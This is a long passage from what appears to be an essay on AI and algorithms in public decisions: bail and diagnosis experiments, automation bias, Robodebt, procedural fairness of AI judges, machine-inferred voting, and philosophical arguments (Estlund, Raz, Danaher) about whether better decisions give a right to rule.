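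It is less clear that GPT-5 was the better judge. The human judges seem to have disliked the cap. The law called for 46 percent of them to apply it, and 31 percent did. Judges who want a disfigured woman to get full compensation may be using discretion that South Dakota's standard gives them, and Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard requires the answer they counted as correct. That defence is much weaker under Wyoming's rule, which some judges also broke. Posner and Saran add that, according to legal realism, judges who depart from formal law to do justice may help the law develop and keep public support. The experiment is also small, with about eight judges for each version of the case, and the 200 runs all came from one model, so they are not independent opinions.

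Other experiments also suggest that models are more consistent than people and stick more closely to rules. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. Unlike the models, the human participants balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, and found that the models' sentences varied much less. But it used the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, so it could not have shown that the judges as a group were too harsh or too lenient.

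Consistency is a drawback if the model is biased, because the model repeats the bias in every case. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment with sexual assault cases in which models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

Experiments with doctors also test the combination of human and machine. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. They had a better diagnostician at hand and gained almost nothing from it. Goh's group got a better result in a 2025 trial with 92 doctors, which tested decisions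 about how to manage a patient's care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. So doctors can learn something from a model, but in neither trial did they clearly add anything to it. (The cases were written ones, and a doctor who examines a real patient may notice things that nobody wrote down.)

The newer experiments weaken one argument for human review, which is that reviewers know facts the algorithm lacks. The best bail judges beat the algorithm by using such facts, but a clerk could put many of them in a file for a language model to read. The reviewer would then need to learn something that isn't in the file, for example by talking to the person, or notice something in it that the model missed. However, none of these experiments put a model in charge of real cases, and a tidy file prepared for an experiment is easier to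 judge than what reaches a court or a clinic.

### Deference and blame

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's advice. A reviewer may follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts, or fail to look for a problem because the machine has not flagged one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of this bias among judges, who often overrule risk scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

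Doctors were more trusting in at least one experiment. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors received advice from a language model and were free to ignore it. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which should have taught them to check the advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of six cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for doctors who received advice without planted errors.

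Reviewers can therefore fail by overruling good advice or by following bad advice, and correcting one failing may worsen the other. If a court tells its judges to trust the score more, they will probably needlessly override it less often but also catch fewer of the score's mistakes. The EU AI Act's duty of oversight includes awareness of automation bias, but Qazi's study of doctors suggests that awareness is not enough.

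A reviewer who misses a machine's mistake may get the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owners. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She was at fault, but her job was to spend hours watching a machine that seldom required intervention, which few people can do well.

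Ben Green argues that rules about oversight can make matters worse in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a human oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.
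3. So the condition does little to prevent the harms that made it seem necessary.
4. It does reassure the public, and it lets agencies and vendors pass the blame to whoever did the overseeing.
5. Oversight rules can therefore legitimise systems that governments should not use at all.

The second premise is the weakest, because people differ. Six of Angelova's 62 judges did what such policies rely on reviewers to do. Even if the whole argument is sound, it doesn't show that removing the reviewers would improve a bad system. Green objects to treating oversight as sufficient grounds for using an algorithm. He would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Reviewers may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who note that people may be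 included to slow a process down, to justify a decision or to be accountable for it. But a reviewer who is accountable without real control is a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

In its report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held that a human's mere presence is not meaningful involvement. According to Crick, it recommended an AI Bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee them, so it did not propose to rely on reviewers alone either. Prior approval resembles Green's remedy because someone would have to defend the system before it decided any cases. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

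### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly automation can go wrong while officials remain responsible on paper. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to recover supposed benefit overpayments. The system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and properly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would make her appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would then get a letter about a debt and have to find old payslips to disprove it.

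Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies. Under Robodebt, ministers and senior officials were still answerable for every debt, but usually nobody investigated before the letter went out. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income had no proper legal basis. Members of an appeals tribunal reached the same conclusion in 2017 and cancelled individual debts. The department did not challenge those rulings in court and kept averaging other people's income until it conceded a test case in November 2019. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

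Robodebt is evidence against the idea that people are safe as long as some official is accountable. It is not evidence against machines that decide better than people, because it relied on crude arithmetic. Appeals to a human worked for those who reached the tribunal, but left the faulty rule in place for everyone else. The failure of ultimate control was worse, because the people who could have withdrawn the system's mandate took years to act after being told what was wrong. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) argues that because faults in automated systems can violate the rights of very many people at once, public law should be able to correct the system as well as the individual decision.

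### When review helps

A reviewer is most likely to help if she has information the machine lacks. The six successful judges in Angelova's study had such information, and so does an official who learns from a claimant that the tax record belongs to somebody else. If the reviewer only rereads the file the machine has already processed, she adds a second opinion on the same evidence, and as machines improve, her opinion will often be less reliable than the machine's output.

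Finding such information and thinking about it takes time, and a judge who decides from a paragraph by the arresting officer or in a five-minute video hearing does not have that time. But time alone is not enough. The federal judges in the car accident experiment had 50 minutes for a single question and, by the experiment's standard, did little better than chance.

A reviewer's independence depends partly on when she sees the machine's answer. A doctor who sees the machine's diagnosis first may look for reasons to agree with it. A hospital could ask her to record her own diagnosis before showing her the machine's, then focus on the cases where the two differ. This would also give her regular practice at deciding unaided, and her skill might decline without it. She also needs to be independent of her employer. The Polish jobcentre advisers could form their own views and still not act on them,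 because their managers discouraged overrides.

Finally, a reviewer needs power over more than the case in front of her. An Australian tribunal member could cancel one debt but not stop the averaging that produced it. A reviewer who finds the same mistake in ten files should be able to suspend the system or require a response from someone who can.

Governments can check whether these conditions produce good decisions by recording each override and following up what happened. Angelova and colleagues conclude that one oversight policy need not suit every judge, since the best judges improve on the algorithm and most would do better to follow it. A city that acted on this might let six of its 62 judges overrule the score and require the other 56 to follow it. An instrumentalist could welcome that arrangement because it would result in fewer mistakes. But most defendants would then have a judge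 who was not allowed to judge the risk they posed, and anyone who thinks that dignity entitles each defendant to a human decision would have to object.

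## Being heard by the one who decides

If a city required 56 of its 62 judges to follow the risk score, those judges could still hold hearings, but nothing a defendant said about his own risk would change their decision. He would have no voice, meaning the opportunity to put his case to those who decide and have it taken into account.

Being heard is valuable for two reasons. First, it gives the decision-maker information. A defendant who missed a court date because he was in hospital can say so, and the judge can take that into account. Second, it acknowledges the speaker. Waldron thinks the law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how its rules apply to them.

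Only acknowledgement could require a human listener. If a machine receives news of the hospital stay and changes its answer, the information has served its purpose, but it is much less clear that a machine can acknowledge anyone.

### Why people want a hearing

In the 1970s the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value a hearing because speaking gives them some control over the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988) that people also value being heard because it shows them that their group regards them as full members. Research in this tradition has found that people who think a procedure was fair accept its result more readily, even when they lose.

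Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested both explanations in a 1990 experiment by setting work targets for 179 students. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it, and others not at all. Students who spoke too late to change anything still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke, and students who spoke in time rated it fairest. So people seem to want both influence and acknowledgement.

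*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews evidence that people must feel that someone took their words seriously. In one study, speaking up even made a procedure seem less fair to people who thought their words had little chance of influencing the result.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), whether a human would review a rejection on appeal, and several other features. If appeals corrected half of all wrongful rejections, they would help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30 percent. Anyone who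 wants appeals only to correct mistakes should therefore want them much more when the system makes more of them.

Offering an appeal made job seekers about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this effect hardly changed with the system's error rate. Putting a human in charge of the final decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10. Perhaps people value an appeal partly for its own sake. But Wang and colleagues did not tell participants how often appeals succeed, and someone comparing two lists of features may prefer the one with an appeal without working out how many mistakes it would correct.

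### Human judges and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia studied whether the public would value a hearing before a machine. In September 2020 they gave each person in a nationally representative sample of 1,710 Americans one story about a man called John Smith, who lost in every version. He was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, seeking bail after the police found marijuana in his car, or awaiting his sentence for manslaughter.

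The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Readers then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

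| Average effect on the fairness rating | Three stories (2020) | Bail only (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the bail study, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as using an algorithm lowered it, so readers rated an algorithm that offered both as no less fair than a human who offered neither. They rated a human who offered both as fairest. The gap between human and algorithm was somewhat wider for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the view that people want a human mainly when the stakes are high.

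Chen and colleagues also asked readers what they thought of the decision-maker. In the bail study, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a good chance to speak for 2 percent. If this is right, people prefer human judges largely because they expect better decisions from them, and the preference may fade as machines prove more accurate. However, these percentages rest on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test.

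They concluded that a hearing helps an algorithm's rating as much as a human's, but their figures leave some doubt. In the bail study, a hearing raised the human's rating by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23. That difference may be due to chance, but the smaller 2020 study also found a larger gain for the human, 0.47 compared with 0.13. The public probably values a hearing before a machine, though perhaps less than a hearing before a person.

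Later experiments have confirmed the gap and found an easy way to close it. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated an AI judge's decisions as less fair, but saw little difference between a human judge and a human working with AI. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. The gap disappeared when a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge barely examined the case.

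Participants in the 2020 and 2021 experiments only read about someone else's hearing. Talking with a current language model, which can ask questions and answer objections, might impress people far more than reading a paragraph about a computer that transcribes speech, or it might irritate them.

### Feeling heard and being heard

Governments have good reason to care how fair a procedure seems, because people who think the courts are unfair may be less willing to obey them. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a public crisis of legitimacy. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that power is rightful, whether or not it is.

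People can think a procedure is fair when it isn't. Participants in the 2026 experiments were satisfied whether the judge studied the case or glanced at it, although the difference could determine whether anyone notices a mistake before a man is sentenced. A court could win approval for a bad algorithm by adding a human signature, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing." The human reviewer closed only part of the gap among Black liberals, who may have had better reasons for suspicion than the participants who were reassured.

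The 1990 experiment with students suggests that an employer who has already made up his mind can make his staff feel better by asking what they think. In 2022 Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia worried that somebody might design an AI court this way, with long hearings that don't affect the decision and soothing but false explanations.

People can also think a fair procedure is unfair. Readers of the bail story believed the algorithm was less accurate than the human, although the story described both as very accurate. If that false belief caused their low ratings, the ratings are not evidence that the procedure wronged John, and the remedy is to give people better information about the algorithm.

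Surveys are good evidence of whether people feel acknowledged. But a defendant whose judge ignored him has a valid complaint even if he felt satisfied, and the approval of 5,000 strangers would not make it less valid.

### Three hours or four minutes

Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit because an assessor wrote that she can walk to the shops. She appeals to an AI, which listens to her for three hours. She explains that she spends the day after each trip in bed. The AI asks how often this happens, finds a supporting note in her medical records, answers each of her other arguments (rejecting most) and restores the benefit. A human official would have given her four minutes, told her he was sorry and upheld the decision.

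The AI plainly makes better use of her information, but it is harder to say which of them acknowledges her. The legal theorist Lon Fuller held that courts are distinctive because the parties take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and that whatever destroys the meaning of their participation destroys adjudication. By that standard, the official hardly held a hearing. Anyone who thinks he still acknowledged her better than the AI did has to explain how he could while paying her almost no attention.

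Paar (2026) would deny that such an AI is possible, arguing that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision with reasons, and that these differences of kind cannot be overcome. Such doubts had more support a few years ago. In 2022, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia could still cite reading programs whose accuracy fell from over 75 percent to 7 percent when an ungrammatical distraction was added to the text. Language models now read whole case files and write opinions. If Paar means that no machine could ask this woman about her bad days and explain why the answer matters, the claim looks mistaken. If Paar means that nobody vouches for the machine's explanation, the claim is close to Susienka's argument from recognition, but after four minutes the official has little explanation to vouch for either.

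A better objection is that changing a ruling does not prove that the AI listened well. It might give in to anyone who argues for three hours. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) points out that a good judge is open to persuasion but does not simply side with the better advocate. In the study, some language models argued each side of 15 questions that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. These models argued with varying skill, and others acted as judge. If replacing a weak advocate with a strong one changes the ruling while the facts and the law stay the same, the ruling depended at least partly on the advocate.

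A government could run the same test on the AI before it hears any real appeals. The official would be much harder to test because they would remember the case the second time.

The woman might still want a person to hear her. If Lind and Tyler are right that people take a hearing as a sign that they belong, it matters what her country conveys by sending her to a machine. It could mean that her case deserves three hours of careful attention, or that none of her fellow citizens will spend an afternoon on it. The wish to be acknowledged gives her a reason to want a human listener, though not one who has only four minutes. It would help if an official took the time to endorse the ruling and explain it to her in person.

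### Letting a machine infer the vote

In an election, the voters decide. A woman who argues with her neighbour about a new tax is therefore speaking to someone who decides, and so is he when he answers. This would change if a machine worked out what citizens wanted and the government acted on the result.

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer briefly interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why a sophisticated version of this shouldn't replace voting. Some of the technology exists. On Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding, participants vote on some of each other's statements and the software infers their votes on the rest, reportedly with 75 to 80 percent accuracy. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of long interviews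 with about 1,000 people and had it predict their answers to a survey. Its predictions matched their answers 85 percent as well as their own answers did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

A machine can be right about most citizens' views and still get the overall result wrong. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support a tax, and the machine mistakes 15 percent of the supporters for opponents and 5 percent of the opponents for supporters. It will report support of 0.85 × 52 + 0.05 × 48 = 46.6 percent and drop the tax, although it is right about almost 90 percent of citizens.

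Even if a machine knew exactly what each person wants, it would still need a rule for combining their preferences into a decision. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates. Four voters rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins with four. If each candidate gets two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by nine points to eight. The machine can't find out which rule the people want by applying one of them, so somebody has to choose the rule.

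### What an accurate inference leaves out

Revel and Pénigaud object to letting a machine decide even if citizens have chosen the rule and the machine never misreads anyone. Part of their case is that citizens could not see how the machine took them into account or share equally in controlling it, but citizens would still lose something if they could do both.

One loss is the act of authorising a government. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking doesn't have her permission, even if he correctly guesses that she would have lent it to him. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient would want because the patient can't answer, but citizens can. The winners of an election had to ask even the people who voted for the losers or stayed at home, and will have to ask them again, though those people arguably never authorised the government. Revel and Pénigaud stress that this authorisation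 is conditional, so a government can lose it.

Citizens would also lose the chance to change their minds through argument. Revel and Pénigaud observe that most of the new tools infer what people want and are not meant to change it. Suppose a town is considering a waste incinerator and one resident opposes it. A month of public argument might convince her. A more capable machine could predict that and count her as a supporter, but it would be acting on an opinion she does not hold, and may never hold if the prediction replaces the argument. She also could not win the town over by persuading her neighbours, because the machine would already have counted the opinions it predicted they would reach.

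AI can help with such arguments without replacing them. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer that talks with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on policies such as the minimum wage. A language model then predicts how strongly each person supports a proposal, and people can correct its predictions about them. In an experiment, 181 people all saw decisions go against them. Those who could explore other participants' stories and hear recordings of them considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted others more, but they did not consistently become more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them.

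Finally, citizens would lose the power to refuse, which matters only when they disagree with the machine. Suppose the machine infers that 60 percent of citizens support a new tax, and 55 percent then sign a petition against it. If the petition prevails, citizens still effectively have a vote, and the machine is just an opinion poll. If the inference prevails, the government can tell citizens that they really want the tax they are rejecting. Revel and Pénigaud, drawing on the philosopher David Estlund, warn that anyone who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can silence opponents in its name. They add that if people thought the machine was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement.

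Even a perfectly accurate machine might not have foreseen the petition, because people sometimes sign in response to how a decision was made. Some of them may want the tax but object to not having been asked.

### Elections represent people badly too

Defenders of inferred preferences can reply that real elections are a poor standard. In Britain's 2024 general election, Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. A voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy cannot say so on the ballot. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public deliberates on an issue, let people express more detailed opinions, but Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8 to 13 percent of those invited typically accept. A machine could ask everyone about everything, in their own language. Someone who supports a small party in a district that a large one always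 wins might find that the machine represents her far better than her ballot does.

This is a good reply to anyone who defends elections as a way of measuring opinion. But elections also let people dismiss a government, even when they measure opinion badly. Labour must face the voters again within about five years of winning, whatever a machine infers about them in the meantime. The poor fit between votes and opinions is therefore a reason to reform the voting system and to give lawmakers better information. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI syntheses of public opinion for the second purpose, to inform public debate without binding anyone.

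As a compromise, a country could let the machine cast the vote it predicts for each citizen unless she changes it, much as participants in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues could correct a prediction. This would count the opinions of people who never vote, and each citizen could still refuse. But a citizen who never checked her vote would not have authorised anything, and if most people never checked, the result would depend mainly on how accurate the predictions were and on who had built the machine.

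## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

A machine that votes on people's behalf only has to identify what they want. A different machine would work out what the government ought to do, whatever people wanted, and it might do this better than voters or ministers. The argument that it should therefore govern is an old one. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good for the city. The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy".

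People have long compared government with medicine to argue that expertise gives a right to rule. When a patient's life is at stake, Estlund (2008) asks in *Democratic Authority*, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?" But a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from skill. Few people have ever consented to their government, so a ruler who appeals to expertise needs some other reason why it should give a right to rule.

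Such a ruler could be claiming authority, which is a right to issue directives that others have a duty to obey, or legitimacy, which means that it is morally permissible for the ruler to govern and coerce. If a state has authority, you have a duty to pay the tax it demands, and if it has legitimacy, it may jail you for refusing. Accuracy is different from both, since a state could use software that never miscalculates a tax bill and still have no right to the money. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with acceptance, accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

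### The argument for rule by the wise

Estlund sets out the case for epistocracy in order to reject it:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone made them.
2. A few people know those standards better than the rest do.
3. Those who know better should therefore have authority over those who know less.

To argue for rule by machine, one replaces the few people in the second premise with an AI system.

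Some democrats reject the first premise because they fear that if politics has correct answers, whoever knows them will become a despot. Estlund thinks rejecting it has unacceptable consequences. Someone who denies that any law is better than another can't say that civil rights campaigners were right, only that they won. They also can't easily explain why a country should hold elections instead of tossing a coin, which is much cheaper and is fair in that no citizen has more influence than another. People prefer elections partly because they expect voters to choose better than a coin.

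The second premise is also hard to deny, because it claims so little. It can be true even if the few make mistakes and nobody agrees on who they are. People can also deserve equal respect without having equally good judgement. For machines, the premise is still mostly a forecast, because the experiments on bail, legal reasoning and diagnosis tested narrow tasks, nothing like running a country.

### "What makes you boss?"

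Estlund attacks the third premise. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy". An accountant may know better than her client how he should spend his salary, but this doesn't entitle her to spend it.

This example shows that something is missing between the second premise and the third. Estlund holds that the missing piece is a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept, and that nobody may rule others by force without one. Racist points of view are not qualified, so a racist's objection to letting Black people vote has no weight. But a qualified point of view can be mistaken. Even if the pope really does know God's will, the state may not force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that he knows it.

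Claims that some citizens are wiser than others face the same problem. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers giving extra votes to economists or college graduates. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups have better judgement, and he thinks that is enough to rule the proposal out. He does not say whether he shares that doubt.

Reasonable people can also doubt the wisdom of voters, but Estlund argues that epistocracy needs more justification than democracy because it formally and permanently subjects some people to others. Under majority rule, a citizen who loses one vote may win the next. Democracy still has to do better than chance. Estlund compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin flip would pick the better policy 50 percent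 of the time, voters 60 percent and a council of experts 80 percent. Estlund would still have the voters decide if reasonable people disputed the experts' superiority.

The economist Bryan Caplan criticized the acceptability requirement in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that the requirement assumes the democracy it is meant to support. Estlund's reply to the charge of circularity is that the requirement includes nothing about voting and could in principle allow another form of government.

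A greater difficulty is that Estlund never fully specifies who counts as qualified. He draws the line where each stage of his argument requires it, and someone who favours rule by machine could draw it elsewhere. If the machine had done better in every public test for twenty years, a citizen's doubts about it might seem closer to doubting that smoking causes cancer than to an atheist's doubts about the pope.

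### Hidden bias and a public record

The most respectable proposal for epistocracy came from John Stuart Mill, who wanted educated people to have more votes. Estlund accepts that a good education helps people rule wisely, but he objects that educated people may share other traits that do more harm than their education does good. For example, when southern American states used literacy tests to keep poor Black citizens from voting, they excluded people who knew a great deal about the worst injustice of their time.

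Mill's defenders could correct the sample by giving extra votes only to a group of graduates with the same mix of race, class and gender as the population. Estlund replies that the group might still contain too many racists, which nobody could realistically check, or have some harmful trait that nobody has thought of. He says that, given the history of privileged groups in power, a person who suspects this is neither crazy nor vicious. He doesn't claim that the suspicion is correct, but he can find no other grounds for dismissing it.

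The objection is weaker against a machine that has been tested in public. Suppose a machine publishes advice on 2,000 local decisions over ten years, such as where to build clinics, and independent auditors compare the results with those of human planners. The machine's record would be direct evidence of how well it would rule, whereas a degree is only indirect evidence. Any hidden bias that made its advice worse on the audited measures would have lowered its score. If it still did better than the planners, a critic could suspect a bias but could not reasonably claim that the bias had outweighed the machine's strengths in those 2,000 cases.

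The critic could object that if the auditors counted the patients each clinic treated, they would not have noticed if the machine neglected villages whose sick people never reach a clinic. The critic could also object that the machine was only an adviser, which somebody could have ignored or replaced. Its record in that role doesn't show how it would behave in power, just as a minister's record under a watchful parliament doesn't show how he would behave as a dictator. And the critic could suspect the machine, like a privileged group, of favouring certain people, because the company or government that built it may have wanted it to.

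Estlund's rule against ranking citizens doesn't apply to machines in the same way. A machine ruler would place all citizens equally below itself, without implying that graduates are wiser than everyone else. People who value equality among citizens may find this less insulting. But the machine's power would still be formal and permanent, and citizens who disagreed with it could never win a later vote, so Estlund's extra burden of justification remains.

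### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In his "service conception", a ruler has authority over you if obeying helps you do what you already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's two conditions. Under the "normal justification thesis", following the ruler's directives must be likely to help you act on the reasons that apply to you better than judging for yourself would. Under the "independence condition", acting on the right reasons must matter more, on the matter in question, than deciding for yourself.

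Suppose a farmer lives beside a river and wants to keep his family safe. He would judge correctly whether to leave in 70 out of 100 storms, and a flood-warning machine would do so in 95. The first condition is met, since he already has reason to avoid drowning and the machine helps him do so. The second is probably met too, because few people think it important to work out for themselves whether a river will flood.

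Raz adds that an order from a genuine authority replaces the reasons it rests on, much as a court's ruling ends the dispute between the parties. So the farmer isn't supposed to weigh the order against his own opinion of the clouds. If he overrules the machine only when he feels sure, and is right four times and wrong 16 times, he makes 5 − 4 + 16 = 17 mistakes. That is fewer than the 30 he would make alone but more than the five he would make by always obeying.

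He could do better still by watching for gross errors. If the machine once tells him to cross a bridge that he can see has collapsed, and he disobeys only then, he makes four mistakes. *Against Deference to Authority* similarly argues that an automatic habit of obedience that allows exceptions is likely to produce better outcomes than the complete deference Raz describes. The machine would then have a good deal of influence, but less than full authority in Raz's sense.

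The two conditions don't require a ruler to be human. Raz does describe exercising authority as imposing duties by expressing an intention to do so, and perhaps a machine has no intentions. A government could avoid this problem by announcing that it will treat the machine's outputs as its own orders.

The conditions limit a machine's authority. Raz applies them person by person and subject by subject, so the machine might have authority over the farmer but not over a hydrologist next door who predicts floods as well as it does. A machine that managed evacuations to save an insurance company money would have no authority over either of them unless its orders also helped them act on their own reasons. A machine could meet the first condition for marriage, by accurately predicting whom each person would be happiest with, yet fail the second. Most people would think it better to choose one's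 own spouse and risk a mistake than to marry on instructions. Choosing a religion or a career is similar.

It is less clear whether politics is something people should decide for themselves. One citizen among ten million hardly decides anything by voting, so she seems to give up little if a machine sets the tax rate. If the independence condition protects only personal choices, Raz's view could let machines do much of the governing. Someone who thinks a people, like a person, can have matters of its own to decide will want to extend the condition to politics. A nation might, for example, prefer to write its own constitution even if a machine would write a better one. Raz has less reason to extend the condition, because he justified democracy by its tendency to produce sound decisions.

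Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, objects to the normal justification thesis itself. A woman whose brother is a brilliant investor would be richer if she did what he told her. She may be foolish to ignore him, but she doesn't seem to violate any duty. Raz can reply that his two conditions are not always sufficient and that other moral considerations may matter. The farmer more plausibly has a duty, because somebody may have to risk their life to rescue him if he stays at home.

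*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis may also leave out part of what makes a democracy legitimate. A citizen who loses a fair vote on a new tax may have a duty to pay it because she and her neighbours had an equal say, even if a committee would have set a better tax. If so, a machine would not gain the parliament's authority just by designing better taxes.

Even where expertise could give someone authority, people have to be able to recognise that expertise. *Authority and Expertise* accepts that political experts may exist but argues that an expert's authority can serve only to make up for people's own unreliability, and that it fails if obeying the expert would raise much the same problems. The farmer may be a poor judge of rivers, but he can still see which warnings came true. Voters who know too little to judge an economic policy may also know too little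 to judge which of two competing machines to obey.

### The threat of algocracy

So far the machine has issued orders like a human ruler. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is concerned with something less dramatic that has already begun. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information on which public decisions rest, and so structure and limit what people can do within it. Officials may still sign every decision. His argument is modelled on the one about epistocracy:

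1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates this concern, which he calls opacity, from the more familiar worry that governments secretly collect people's data. A government could get everyone's consent to use their data and still make decisions that nobody can follow. His example is an Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a toaster. The system is efficient, and workers know its general purpose, but they can't find anything without it. He fears that citizens will come to depend on government algorithms in the same way.

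Danaher argues that respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors an algorithm uses. He rejects the possible defense that knowing its general purpose is enough, for example that a taxpayer could accept an audit because she knows the software looks for likely tax evaders. He expects this scrutiny to be hard because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, machine-learning systems form rules that their own programmers can't always explain, and each new algorithm interacts with many older ones.

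Yet Danaher doubts that people should resist by blocking or dismantling the systems. They are already everywhere and hard to notice. They also do a lot of good, for example by catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. They may be fairer too, if their designers can remove biases that officials would bring to the same decisions. Danaher can't dismiss these benefits, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results.

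He then considers four ways of keeping the algorithms while preserving people's part in decisions:

- Humans could review what the algorithms decide. But nobody can properly review an opaque system, and only experts could review one that is merely complicated, so citizens would exchange algocracy for epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's minds. Modest improvements would not let anyone follow a calculation over billions of records, and the rich might get them first.
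- Citizens could record officials as closely as officials record them, a practice called sousveillance. This would give citizens more data but no better understanding of how the state uses it.
- Each citizen could have an algorithm of their own to interpret the government's. But citizens lack the large datasets that governments and companies hold, and they would have to trust whoever built their assistant.

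Danaher notes that when humans and computers played chess as teams, strong players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too much. (Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.) A citizen might therefore get the best results from an assistant by simply doing what it says, but this wouldn't restore her part in government.

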